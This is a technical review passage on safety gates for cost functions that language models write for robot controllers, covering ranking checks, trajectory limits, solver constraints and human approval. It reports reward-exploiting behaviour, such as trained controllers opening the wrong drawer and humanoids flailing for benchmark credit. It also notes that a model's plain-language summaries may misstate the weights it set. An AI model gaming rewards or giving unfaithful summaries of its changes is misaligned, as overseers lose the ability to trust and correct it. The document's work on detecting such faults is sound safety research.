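The clearest evidence that a success rate can mislead comes from learned visual rewards, where a trained model, rather than a written formula, scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and an instruction. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one such model, Robometer, to train the controller of a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. It also raised the rate of wrong-object failures, in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead, by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers trained the same controller on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

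The effect also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials per condition, the controller opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. The usual score for such a model is the chance that a randomly chosen success outranks a randomly chosen failure, and Robometer's was 0.850, where 0.5 is guessing. Against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539. The overall score is an average over both kinds of failure:

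$$A=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, about 17% here. The other failures mostly made little progress and were easy to rank below a success. Even a model that *always* ranked the wrong drawer above the right one would have scored about 0.76 overall.

Training favours any outcome that scores above the runs it can replace, whether or not a better outcome exists. In an idealized form of such training, the new share of an outcome $c$ is

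$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where $p_0(c)$ is its share before training, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ a number that sets how gently training proceeds. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. If every run scored its group's average and $\beta$ were 0.6, successes would grow from 17% to about 27% and wrong-object failures from 14% to about 21%.

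MPPI applies this same exponential weighting to its samples, with $\beta$ as the temperature and the reward as the negative cost. A generated cost that rates the wrong drawer much better than the average sample could therefore pull an MPPI plan towards it, even if the right drawer scores best. This is an inference from the two formulas, since Luo and colleagues tested trained controllers. Confusion between objects is likely to be more consistent in a written cost. If the function names the wrong drawer, the robot will open that drawer in nearly every run, which is easy to see. The mixed pattern is more likely when the function picks its object at run time, for example "the nearest red cube".

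Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that takes place before any training:

1. Run the untrained controller once from each of a fixed set of starting states.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can occur in place of any other outcome, so these failures are compared with the average of all runs. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube and not a decoy. The controller chose a cube by its position, so runs that stacked the decoy took the place of successful runs, and they were compared with successes only.

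The check took 120 to 512 runs, while training once took 5,040. Its prediction held in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. On the stacking task, they considered three arrangements of the cubes and predicted trouble in one. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Nine out of nine is a good record, but the sample is small. By the formula for clean runs, it would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% even if the studies were independent, which they aren't, because they share two tasks and a research group.

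For a generated cost, the equivalent would be to run the fallback cost in simulation, label the outcomes and score them with the new cost. This is a ranking test with many more motions. It saves less effort here than it did for Luo and colleagues, because an optimizing controller needs no training and the gate can simulate the new cost directly for about the same effort. Their practice of counting wrong-object runs separately still applies, since a rising success rate can hide those runs.

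Robometer's designers recommend ending a run once the model's estimated chance of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer runs by Luo and colleagues, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. There is a similar risk in NARRATE, which uses the value of the generated cost to decide that a subtask is finished. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever an object that the instruction did not name had moved. This failed on the drawer task because successful runs often nudged the other drawers. A gate that rejects every run with such movement would reject sound costs for the same reason, so it needs a threshold. Luo and colleagues counted a wrong drawer only if it opened more than 20 mm further.

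### Errors that the simulator shares with the cost

A simulated robot may do things that the real one cannot. In one demonstration, Yu and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot four instructions in turn, and by the end it stood on its hind legs and did a moonwalk. According to the notes in Google DeepMind's *language_to_reward_2023*, the code repository for the paper, the demonstration used an older model of the robot with "unrealistically strong actuators". A gate using that model would have passed a motion that might be beyond the real motors. The gate should use the torque and speed limits of the actual hardware and record how close each run comes to them. Replaying a few real motions in the simulator with the same commands is an easy way to find out whether the model is too strong.

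Contact is harder to simulate than free movement. After measuring sizes, masses and friction in a laboratory, Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 small cubes, both on a real table and in the simulators. They then paired each simulated cube with a real one to minimize the total distance between them. The closest simulator, ManiSkill, was off by 2.52 cm on average, and the second-closest, MJX, by 3.97 cm. A tumbling stack is an extreme case, and an arm moving through free air is far more predictable. But when a task involves knocking, pushing or dropping, simulation cannot establish whether the robot will stay within a 2 cm tolerance.

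For the reaching arm, version E passes in simulation because the simulator and the cost both place the edge of the person's area at 0.80 m, although the real edge is at 0.70 m. Running 300 simulations instead of 60 would not reveal the error, because every run would use the same wrong edge.

As in the slope test, E fails if the gate takes the person's position from the robot's sensors and the sensors are right. E still passes if the cost and the simulator rely on the same bad measurement. The gate can also move the simulated person by 10 cm in either direction, which exposes the fixed number in the code but also makes the gate refuse version A. That refusal is arguably correct, since a version that reads the boundary as an input would pass.

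## Setting limits on the trajectory the optimizer returns

The gate loads the new cost function into a second copy of the controller, gives it the robot's current state and runs the optimizer once. The optimizer returns a planned trajectory, a list of predicted states and commands that covers the horizon. Without sending the plan to the motors, the gate compares it with trajectory limits, which are fixed bounds on quantities such as position, speed and force. If the plan breaks any of these limits, the gate does not load the cost function into the controller that runs the robot.

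One solve takes about as long as one control cycle, a tenth of a second in CoRAL, while many varied simulated runs take minutes or hours. The check works well for finding faults that appear immediately, such as a weight so large that the arm lunges at its target.

### Measuring the plan

The gate first confirms that every number in the plan is finite and that the plan starts where the robot is. It then computes speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from the differences between neighbouring steps. If $q_k$ is a joint's position at step $k$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps,

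$$v_k=\frac{q_{k+1}-q_k}{\Delta t},\qquad a_k=\frac{v_{k+1}-v_k}{\Delta t},\qquad j_k=\frac{a_{k+1}-a_k}{\Delta t}$$

Contact forces come from the controller's own physics model. Clearance is the shortest distance between any part of the robot and any object on its map.

Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving vehicles, runs a check of this kind on every planned path. Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* lists tests for undefined numbers, bends too sharp for the vehicle, high acceleration and jerk, and fast steering. Autoware's developers did not build the check for generated cost functions, but the tests do not depend on who wrote the function.

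A gradient-based solver also reports whether it converged, ran out of time or iterations, or found no motion that satisfies the constraints. The gate should accept the result only if the solver converged. MPPI has no equivalent status because it always returns an average of its samples. The gate can instead check those samples and reject the cost function if nearly all of them break a limit.

The last measurement is the distance between the new plan and the one the robot is following. A new instruction is supposed to change the motion, so limiting this distance over the whole plan would reject many sound cost functions. Autoware measures the shift only near the vehicle, and by default allows 0.5 m sideways and 1 m forwards. A robot arm would need much smaller limits, but its new plan should also stay close to the present one for the next few tenths of a second, and may differ after that.

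In MPPI, this measurement can be misleadingly small because one update moves the old plan only a little, no matter how bad the new cost function is. The trial solve should therefore repeat the update until the plan stops changing.

### Where the limits come from

Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives the limits of a common research arm, the Franka Research 3. For work near people, the main source is ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* summarizes its 2025 revision.

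| Limit | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | actuator data | second joint: ±1.84 rad |
| Joint speed | actuator data | second joint: 2.62 rad/s, less near the ends of its range |
| Joint acceleration and jerk | actuator data | 10 rad/s² and 5,000 rad/s³ |
| Joint torque | actuator data | 87 Nm for the first four joints, 12 Nm for the last three |
| Position and clearance | map of the workspace | reaching arm: no further than 0.82 m |
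| Speed in reduced-speed operation | ISO 10218 | at most 250 mm/s |
| Contact force and pressure | ISO 10218 | depends on the type of contact |

The Franka arm aborts a motion that breaks one of its actuator limits. A gate that tests the same limits mainly prevents an unexpected stop in the middle of a task. It must use the right numbers, though, because the permitted speed falls as a joint nears the end of its range. For the second joint moving towards its upper end, the limit in radians per second is

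$$\dot q_{\max}(q)=\min\Big(2.62,\ \max\big(0,\,-0.2517+\sqrt{2\times 2.585\,(1.8361-q)}\,\big)\Big)$$

At 0.1 rad from the end of the joint's range, the speed limit is 0.47 rad/s. A plan that moves the joint at 1 rad/s there would make the arm stop with an error, even though that speed is well below the joint's maximum speed of 2.62 rad/s.

Any plan that obeys the acceleration limit will also pass the jerk test, because with 0.1 seconds between steps, the largest allowed change in acceleration, from −10 to +10 rad/s², produces a jerk of only 200 rad/s³ in the plan. The real jerk depends on how the low-level controller fills in the motion between steps, so the gate has to test that filled-in motion.

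The 250 mm/s limit is for manual operation, also known as teach mode, which is how KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* discusses reduced speed. It is not a general limit for robots that work automatically behind a fence. By default, the speed limiter must also meet PL d or SIL 2, a high grade of reliability for safety controls that an ordinary program can't provide. The robot's own safety controller therefore has to enforce the limit while the robot moves, and the gate's copy of the limit only helps to find a bad cost function earlier.

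For applications where a robot and a person can come into contact, the revised standard contains separate force and pressure limits. It distinguishes a body part that the robot clamps from one that it pushes aside. These limits used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, most of which is now in Part 2 of ISO 10218. Both parts of ISO 10218 have been harmonised standards under European law since 7 September 2026. But ISO (2025) restricts the series to industrial workplaces where the public is excluded and the operators are working adults, so designers of home or hospital robots have to find limits elsewhere.

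Limits based on the workspace need a margin for measurement error. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a kitchen robot that checks every planned motion against a 3D model of the scene built from camera images. The calibration between camera and robot is accurate to within a centimetre in position and to one or two degrees in angle. An error of two degrees shifts the estimated position of an object one metre from the camera by about 3.5 cm, which a clearance limit of 2 cm would not cover.

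### What a tight limit costs

If a limit is too tight, the gate rejects sound cost functions. For the reaching arm, an engineer might set the position limit at 0.80 m, exactly where the person's area starts. The gate would then reject Version A, which stops at 0.81 m, even though the operator accepts that position.

Simple limits tend to be restrictive. Franka Robotics suggests a fixed range and speed for each joint as an alternative to its position-dependent formula. For the second joint, these limits reduce the range from ±1.84 to ±1.55 rad and the speed from 2.62 to 1 rad/s. The joint can safely move at the full 2.62 rad/s in the middle of its range, so a gate that uses the fixed limits could reject a sound cost function that implements the instruction "be faster". Applying a 250 mm/s limit to all automatic motion would be even stricter, since the arm's tool can move at up to 3 m/s.

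Loose limits can let dangerous plans through. Autoware's default limit for sideways acceleration is 9.8 m/s², as strong as gravity, and its default for the difference between planned and actual speed is 100 m/s. These limits will catch a plan full of corrupt numbers, but hardly any plan that is merely dangerous. A check can use two thresholds instead of one. Autoware's *Control Validator* does this for the vehicle's heading, with a warning at the lower threshold and an error at the higher one. For a new cost, crossing the lower threshold could send the change to a person.

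A refused plan also does not prove that the cost is bad. MPPI plans depend on random samples, so a sound cost can produce one that just crosses a limit. Hong and colleagues' robot tries another candidate motion when it finds no path with enough clearance or cannot reach a grasp. Across four pouring tasks with ten trials each, its mean success rate was 72.5% with retries and 25% without. The language model in this system requests actions from a fixed list and writes no costs, so these rates do not apply here. The gate can still allow a second or third solve, but someone has to set the number beforehand, as with simulated runs.

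### When the fault lies beyond the horizon

The reaching arm starts at 0.2 m, has a top speed of 0.25 m/s and plans one second ahead, as in the simulated runs. Its first plan ends at 0.45 m under all five versions of the cost, so all five plans satisfy a position limit of 0.82 m.

If the gate repeats the check in every cycle, it rejects version B when the end of the plan passes 0.82 m. By then the real arm is at 0.57 m, 25 cm behind that point, and the new cost has been controlling its motion for about 1.5 seconds (about 2.3 seconds if the arm started at 0 m).

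| Version | End of first 1 s plan | Arm's position at first refusal | End of a 3 s trial plan | Verdict on the 3 s plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 0.45 m | no refusal | 0.81 m | accepted |
| B (weak penalty) | 0.45 m | 0.57 m | 0.90 m | refused |
| C (bonus) | 0.45 m | 0.57 m | 0.95 m | refused |
| D (no minimum) | 0.45 m | 0.57 m | 0.95 m | refused |
| E (person closer) | 0.45 m | no refusal | 0.81 m | accepted |

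The last two columns show one remedy, which is to use a longer horizon for the trial solve only. To find B before the arm moves, the plan must cover the 62 cm from the start to the limit, which takes just under 2.5 seconds. The horizon has to fit the task. In *Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes costs for an arm that MPPI controls with a horizon of 1.2 seconds, on tasks that may take up to 20 seconds. The costs also come in stages, so even a much longer first plan might never reach the terms for the last stage.

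Planning over a longer horizon can also produce a motion that the robot would never make. In the shelf example from the previous section, a three-second plan goes around the shelf, but the two-second plans that the controller uses leave the robot standing still. The gate can avoid this by simulating one run in the controller's own model, in which it plans with the normal horizon, moves the predicted robot forward and plans again.

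Another remedy is to require that the robot can still stay safe from the state at the end of the plan, for example by braking. Autoware applies a simple form of this condition. The planned path must be at least as long as the vehicle's stopping distance at a deceleration of 5 m/s², minus a 2 m margin. At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 10 m, so the path must be at least 8 m long. For the reaching arm, suppose the brakes can decelerate it at 1 m/s². At the end of its first plan it would need another 3 cm to stop, so it would come to rest at 0.48 m, far from the person.

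Version B meets this condition as easily as A. The condition establishes that a safe continuation exists, but not that the optimizer would select it under the new cost. It is useful for keeping a robot from entering situations with no safe way out, but much less useful for finding a bad cost in advance.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, measured the effect of both remedies on motion. Their simulated arm moved a heavy load past an obstacle with weakened motors, from 100 random starting positions. People wrote the cost, and the solver treated the obstacle as a hard constraint within the horizon. With a horizon of six 0.04-second steps, 53% of runs avoided a collision. With 15 steps, 84% did, though extending the horizon beyond ten steps added little. When the solver also had to end each plan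 in a state that a neural network rated as safe, between 80% and 88% of runs avoided a collision at every horizon.

The end-state condition increased average planning time from 10–23 milliseconds to 29–35. On a real arm with a virtual obstacle, eight of ten runs were free of collisions with the condition and three of ten without it. A third method, which corrects the commands after planning, did about as well as the end-state condition in simulation, but only four of its ten runs on the real arm were free of collisions. Ten runs are too few to say much about the size of these differences.

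The remaining remedy is the check in every cycle. It works only if the robot can stop in the distance that is left when a plan first crosses the limit. At speed $v$ with horizon $T$, that distance is $vT$. The robot travels $v\,t_c$ during one control cycle before it reacts, and then $v^2/2a$ while it brakes with deceleration $a$, so the horizon must satisfy

$$T>t_c+\frac{v}{2a}$$

With a cycle of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the reaching arm needs a horizon of at least 0.23 seconds, and its horizon is one second. With the same cycle and braking, a mobile robot moving at 2.5 m/s needs at least 1.35 seconds, so with a one-second horizon it would stop almost 90 cm past the limit.

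For a new cost, only the longer trial plan of the three rejects B before the arm moves. The check in every cycle is still useful because the trial plan starts from a single state and people may move after the gate has accepted the cost. The controller's response to such a rejection is a separate design choice.

### Limits inside the solver

An engineer can also give 0.82 m to the solver as a hard constraint. The solver then looks for the best motion within the limit, while a test after solving can only accept or reject the result. Under the constraint, versions B, C and D all stop at 0.82 m, so the arm does no harm and nobody has to reject a trajectory.

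The constraint also hides the fault, because a gate that runs its trial solve with the constraint on gets an acceptable plan from three bad costs. The gate should either solve once without the constraint or read the multiplier, which many solvers report and which measures how hard the cost pushes against the constraint. For the resting position, the multiplier is zero under A, 3.2 under B, 3.8 under C and 4.0 under D.

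A solver may return a plan that violates its constraints. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of horizons, the method with the end-state condition failed in 83 of 500 runs. In 72 of those failures, the solver had returned plans that broke the condition while the arm was still in a state that the network rated as safe. The problem has many local solutions and the neural network's output changes abruptly, so the search can end without finding a plan that meets every constraint. Checking the returned plan against the constraints takes almost no computation and would detect these violations.

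Plain MPPI has no hard constraints except caps on the commands, and the same is true of Lu and colleagues' controller. It uses fixed cost terms to discourage large contact forces, high joint speeds and disturbance of other objects, but a heavily weighted generated term can outweigh them. For CoRAL, Cicek and colleagues likewise prompt the language model to write contact requirements and force limits as weighted terms. With such controllers, the test after solving may be the only place to enforce these limits absolutely.

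Software between the gate and the motors can change the plan again. For example, Franka supplies optional functions that alter commands to fit the arm's limits. These functions prevent some aborted motions, but they can also hide violent motion in the original plan, so the gate should test the plan before they act on it.

### A learned constraint layer for MPPI

Researchers have looked for something firmer than a penalty that still fits the way MPPI works. Ezeji, Ziegltrum and colleagues (2025), in *BC-MPPI*, change how much each sampled motion counts. A neural network, trained beforehand on simulated flights, estimates the probability that a sample satisfies each constraint. The controller multiplies the sample's usual share of the average by those probabilities. In the notation used earlier for MPPI, sample $i$ counts in proportion to

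$$e^{-(S_i-\rho)/\lambda}\;\prod_j P_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that sample $i$ satisfies constraint $j$. A sample that is likely to hit something has almost no influence on the plan.

The experiments used a simulated quadrotor that flew to a target past 3 to 15 obstacles. Some obstacles stood still and others moved along circular, diagonal or wave-shaped paths. In the hardest scenes, both the target and the obstacles' paths were random. People wrote the cost functions, so the experiments tested constraint handling but not cost functions written by a language model.

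A version of MPPI with only a penalty for violations never reached the target in any scene, and its collisions rose quickly as obstacles were added. Ezeji and colleagues conclude that penalties alone cannot enforce safety. But this particular penalty probably caused much of the failure, since the controller never reached the target even with three fixed obstacles. The penalty is a flat 1,000 for any violation, so it doesn't indicate which direction leads out of the violation. The printed formula also adds up the distances along the three axes instead of measuring in a straight line. If the experiments used that formula, the penalty covers only about a third of the volume of a spherical obstacle.

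The difference between BC-MPPI and ordinary MPPI, which discarded unsafe samples in these experiments, is smaller. BC-MPPI kept further from fixed obstacles and about as far from moving ones. It had fewer collisions in the most complex scenes, but its control rate was lower in nearly all scenes because the network takes time to run. The paper does not give numbers for collisions or control rates, so the size of the trade-off between them is unknown.

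The network also predicted poorly, explaining about 8% of the variation in constraint violations on test data. This may be because its 113 inputs describe the drone's state and planned commands but not where the obstacles are.

Even with a perfect network, this would not be a hard constraint. Like the fixed collision penalty in the driving cost, the factor cancels out if it is the same for every sample, even if each has only a 1% chance of being safe. The average of several safe samples can also be unsafe, so a gate would have to test the final plan. The gate could use the estimated probabilities. Ezeji and colleagues suggest handing control to a simpler, verified mode when these probabilities fall below a set bound.

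### Faulty costs within every limit

Limits rule out motions that are never acceptable, but they don't catch most mistakes about the task. An arm that opens the wrong drawer at a moderate speed breaks none of them. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated trials, the arm had to place a blackboard eraser on a box and let go. The language model's revised cost still rewarded holding the eraser in the last stage, so the arm never placed it. Holding an eraser motionless doesn't break any limit on speed, force or clearance.

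The limits can also be wrong. As in the earlier checks, version E passes unless the gate takes the person's position from the sensors. With the sensed position, the limit becomes 0.72 m, the three-second trial plan fails at once, and the check run every cycle rejects E when the arm is at 0.47 m.

A sensing error can also affect both the plan and the check. Hong and colleagues' kitchen robot succeeded in nine of ten attempts to move fruit into a bowl. In the failed attempt, the system misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view. The planned motion passed the check because it was free of collisions in the reconstructed scene, but the real arm hit something on the way to the grasp.

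Predicted forces depend on the physics model in the same way. Lu and colleagues took 20 generated cost programs that had succeeded in simulation and ran each one twice on a real arm, with the objects moved. Eight of the 40 runs failed, mostly because of poor grasps. The researchers suspect the friction values, which a vision-language model had guessed from the objects' appearance. In one case, the controller predicted a firm grip on a 3D-printed cup, but the real cup slipped. A limit on predicted grip force would have relied on the same guessed friction values.

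## Asking a person to approve the change

Automatic checks can all miss a misread instruction if the tests contain the same misunderstanding as the cost function. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant, and anyone standing beside the robot can see where people are. A program lacks this information unless someone supplies it, which is the best reason to ask a person to approve a new cost function before the controller loads it.

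The faults a person can catch depend on what the approval gate shows them. The entries below are inferences from the kinds of fault, not experimental results.

| What the approver sees | Faults they could notice | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Code | wrong object, missing term, reversed sign, fixed position | programming, the controller's conventions, how costs add up over a motion |
| Old and new weights | a change nobody asked for, a weight of zero | what each term does and which values are normal |
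| Summary in everyday language | misread instruction | what they asked for |
| Simulated run | wrong object, strange motion, unfinished task | what the task should look like |

### Reading the code or the weights

Even experts misjudge very short reward functions. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people with reinforcement learning experience had an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid. The agent had to keep itself fed, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid.

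One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The agent collected this reward at every step, so its best plan was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though each number looks sensible on its own. Most participants (83%) judged states one at a time, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. An optimizing controller also adds up its cost over the horizon, so someone who approves a cost function one term at a time can make the same mistake.

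These participants wrote their own reward functions. An approver may look more critically at a function someone else wrote, but will rarely spend an hour on it.

Approval is closer to choosing between finished functions, which is what Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked of 11 practitioners on the same hungry-and-thirsty task. Some of the time the participants also saw a score that summarizes a ranking test in one number:

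$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward ranks in the same order as a human expert, and $Q$ is the number that it ranks in the opposite order. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the expert's judgement. A reward that matches the expert's ranking on 12 of 15 pairs, with no ties, scores 0.6. Participants' success rate at picking rewards that trained good agents rose by 41% when they had the score.

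Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later tested the score on weights in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see pairs of landings, with the total reward of each landing and the expert's preference in each pair. Six also saw the score. Agents trained with the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny and the results varied widely within each, though the difference was statistically significant. Both groups could have counted the wrongly ranked pairs themselves, so the score probably helped by doing the counting for them.

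A gate could print this score beside the list of changed weights. The score should not replace the rule that some pairs must always be ranked correctly, because a cost function that ranks 14 of 15 pairs correctly scores 0.87 even if its one error is to rank hitting a person as better than stopping short.

An approver who reads a list of settings has to know how the controller treats each one. In *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, Pershing, Stone and colleagues describe an approval step they built at Brigham Young University for a laboratory device with two heaters and two temperature sensors. A language model translates the operator's request into new controller settings, and the operator answers "y" or "n" before the software applies them. The paper does not measure how many bad changes operators refuse or how long they take to decide.

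One of its tests shows how an approved change can fall short of the request. Asked to keep a temperature between 38 and 42 °C and its heater between 20% and 70%, the model proposed exactly those limits. The heater stayed in its range, but the temperature briefly rose above 42 °C, because the controller treats temperature limits as soft penalties and heater limits as hard constraints. An operator could not tell this from the numbers alone. In another test, the model included settings that were already at their default values, which gives the operator more to read but no additional changes to approve.

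### The driving system's summaries

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* describes the most developed approval step of the systems covered here. GPT-4o-mini receives the current weights, a description of the traffic scene and the passenger's request. It returns a restatement of the goal, new ratings for the cost terms, a new target speed, and a description of the changes in simple language. The prompt forbids any mention of weights, parameters or cost in the description.

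The passenger sees only the description and a question asking whether this is the behaviour they intended. If they object, the software adds the objection to the conversation and the model writes a new proposal. The passenger can object as many times as they want. The controller receives the new weights only after the passenger agrees.

The paper illustrates the loop with four exchanges in simulation. In the table, the values before each arrow come from the paper's separate runs of the request without a correction.

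| Request | Correction | Speed rating | Target speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy." | feeling better, drive normally | 5 → 6 | 10 → 10 m/s |
| "I am running super late, be super fast." | keep it safe, there is a lot of traffic | 7 → 5 | 15 → 12 m/s |
| "Be conservative." | don't be too slow | 4 → 5 | 10 → 10 m/s |
| "I am running late." | very late, be quick | 7 → 8 | 15 → 20 m/s |

In all four cases, the numbers moved in the direction of the correction. But the corrections were changes of mind or extra wishes. No passenger caught a proposal that misread the request, and the paper does not measure how often passengers would catch one. The paper also found that correcting a proposal before driving led to weights similar to those from making the two requests one after the other. The advantage of the approval step is that the car never drives with the first set of weights.

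The descriptions give a passenger little help in judging a proposal. Seven of the eight include a promise of safety or collision avoidance, even those for passengers in a hurry, so the promise doesn't help anyone tell a cautious proposal from an aggressive one. After the passenger who was "super late" asked for more care, the model described its new target speed, 12 m/s, as slightly increased. That is lower than the 15 m/s for the original request but higher than the 10 m/s in the calmer settings, and the passenger cannot tell which comparison is intended. "Target speed 43 km/h, previously 36" would be shorter and clearer, if the car had been using the calmer target.

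The description may also not match the ratings. The paper acknowledges doubts about whether language models explain their outputs faithfully, and does not claim to resolve them. Its remedy is to let the passenger make further requests while the car is moving, which helps with a jerky ride but comes too late to prevent a collision. Because one model writes both the ratings and the description, if it reverses a sign by mistake, the description will probably still give the intended effect rather than the actual one.

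Software could instead produce the description by filling in a fixed template with the old and new target speeds, the terms whose converted weights changed most, and the smallest predicted distance to another vehicle. This description cannot contradict the weights, but it can still leave out something important.

### An accurate summary of weights that led to a crash

The ramp-merge collision in the same paper happened in a separate test that had no approval step. Even an approval step with a perfectly accurate summary would probably not have prevented it.

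The weights suited the description given to the model, in which the car had already joined a clear lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. A truthful summary would have been something like "The car will speed up promptly to match the traffic, and the ride may be less smooth." Most passengers would accept that from a car that has just merged.

But the car was still approaching the lane, and the other driver did not give way. The summary would have described the change correctly, but the passenger would have had no reason to ask when it would take effect.

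Showing the ratings would hardly have helped either. After the correction "drive normally" in the first exchange, the model rated speed 6 and acceleration 4. The weights that led to the crash came from ratings of 7 and 3. The other four ratings were the same, and so was the collision weight after conversion. The description of the "drive normally" ratings promised responsive driving with "safety and comfort". (The test with those ratings used a different merge with cooperative traffic, so it does not show that they would have avoided the crash on the ramp.)

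The condition under which the change is valid was missing. The approver should see it, for instance as "for use after the car has joined the lane", and the software should use the sensors to confirm that the condition is met before it loads the weights. In a third run, the researchers used cautious weights while the car had to yield and the faster ones once it had a safe gap, and the merge worked. The paper suggests that either a person or a program that classifies camera scenes could make the switch. A person who does this is approving the timing of the change as well as the change itself, and has to be watching the road.

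### Watching a simulated run

People can judge a video of a simulated run without knowing any formulas, and they are good at noticing motion that looks wrong. They are much worse at judging quantities they cannot see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a small test of both abilities. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, reinforcement learning trained simulated robots on them, and two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips for how fully each robot completed its task. The table shows the correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's own score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

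| Tasks | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Arm handles objects (Meta-World) | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies move or reach (Gym MuJoCo) | 0.57 |
| Arm assists a person (Assistax) | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walks or crawls (HumanoidBench) | 0.26 |

The raters scored the assistance tasks too generously, averaging 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark averaged 0.24. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right place. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

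The figure for the humanoids is low for a different reason. The benchmark gave credit to robots that moved forward by flailing, but the raters did not, and the raters were arguably right. Of 73 ratings of how natural these motions looked, 70 were the lowest possible.

Two raters who already know the tasks are a very small sample, and learned policies may move more strangely than an optimizing controller does. Still, a gate that shows an approver a video can easily add the quantities the approver can't see in it, such as the peak contact force and the smallest distance to a person, along with the limit for each.

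Having a model judge the video instead would not solve the problem. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 judged poor runs about as accurately as the people did, but on the best runs its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the people. An approver at the end of a series of checks mostly sees runs that look good, and the model did worst on those.

The scene in the video matters as much as the viewer. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, 25 of the 30 rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked in every layout. Eleven people therefore submitted a reward that would have looked fine in a video of that easy layout but failed in at least one other.

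Scenes with little traffic can also reveal flaws in a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) gives the example of an automated car whose reward caused it to crash on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. In tests with simulated designers instead of people, the paper's method for choosing scenes led to better rewards than choosing at random or favoring difficult scenes.

Traffic can hide the effect of a change, as it did when the driving system merged. With the weights for "drive normally", the car averaged 3.50 m/s and merged in 10 seconds. The weights for "We are very late, please be quick" doubled its target speed from 10 to 20 m/s, but it still took 10 seconds and averaged 3.52 m/s. The car steered more sharply, but a passenger who watched only the merge would not learn how fast it would go once the road cleared.

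A person can't watch 300 runs, so the gate should pick three: the one that came closest to breaking a limit, the one where the old and new cost functions produced the most different motion, and an ordinary one for comparison.

### What the reaching arm's operator sees

The model might summarize the reaching arm's cost as "the arm keeps out of the person's area". This fits versions A, B and E equally well because each penalizes entering the area, though it isn't strictly true of A, where the arm stops 1 cm inside. The summary gives the penalty's purpose but not its strength or where the area starts. The model could also produce the same sentence for C and D if it described the intended penalty rather than the actual one.

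| What the operator sees | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $g$ and $p$ | 10, 190 | 10, 10 | 10, −5 | 10, −10 | 10, 190 |
| Intrusion in a simulated run | 1 cm | 10 cm | 40 cm | 70 cm | 1 cm |
| Stopping point drawn on a live camera image | 1 cm inside | 10 cm inside | 40 cm inside | 70 cm inside | 11 cm inside |

An operator who knows that penalties should be positive can reject C and D by reading the list of weights. But B's equal weights look balanced, and A's weight of 190 looks like a mistake. In a simulated run, B's fault is visible if the video marks the edge of the area, but the operator can't tell a 1 cm intrusion from a 3 cm one by eye and needs a printed number.

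The operator's review adds the most for version E. If the gate draws the planned stopping point on a live image of the workspace, the operator can see that the point lies well inside the space around the person. Most earlier checks could find E only if the robot's sensors had located the person correctly, but the operator can see where the person is. A better summary would prompt the operator to check this: "The arm will stop 1 cm inside the area around the person. It assumes that the area starts at the 80 cm mark." The operator's answer is out of date as soon as the person moves.

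### When approval is worth the delay

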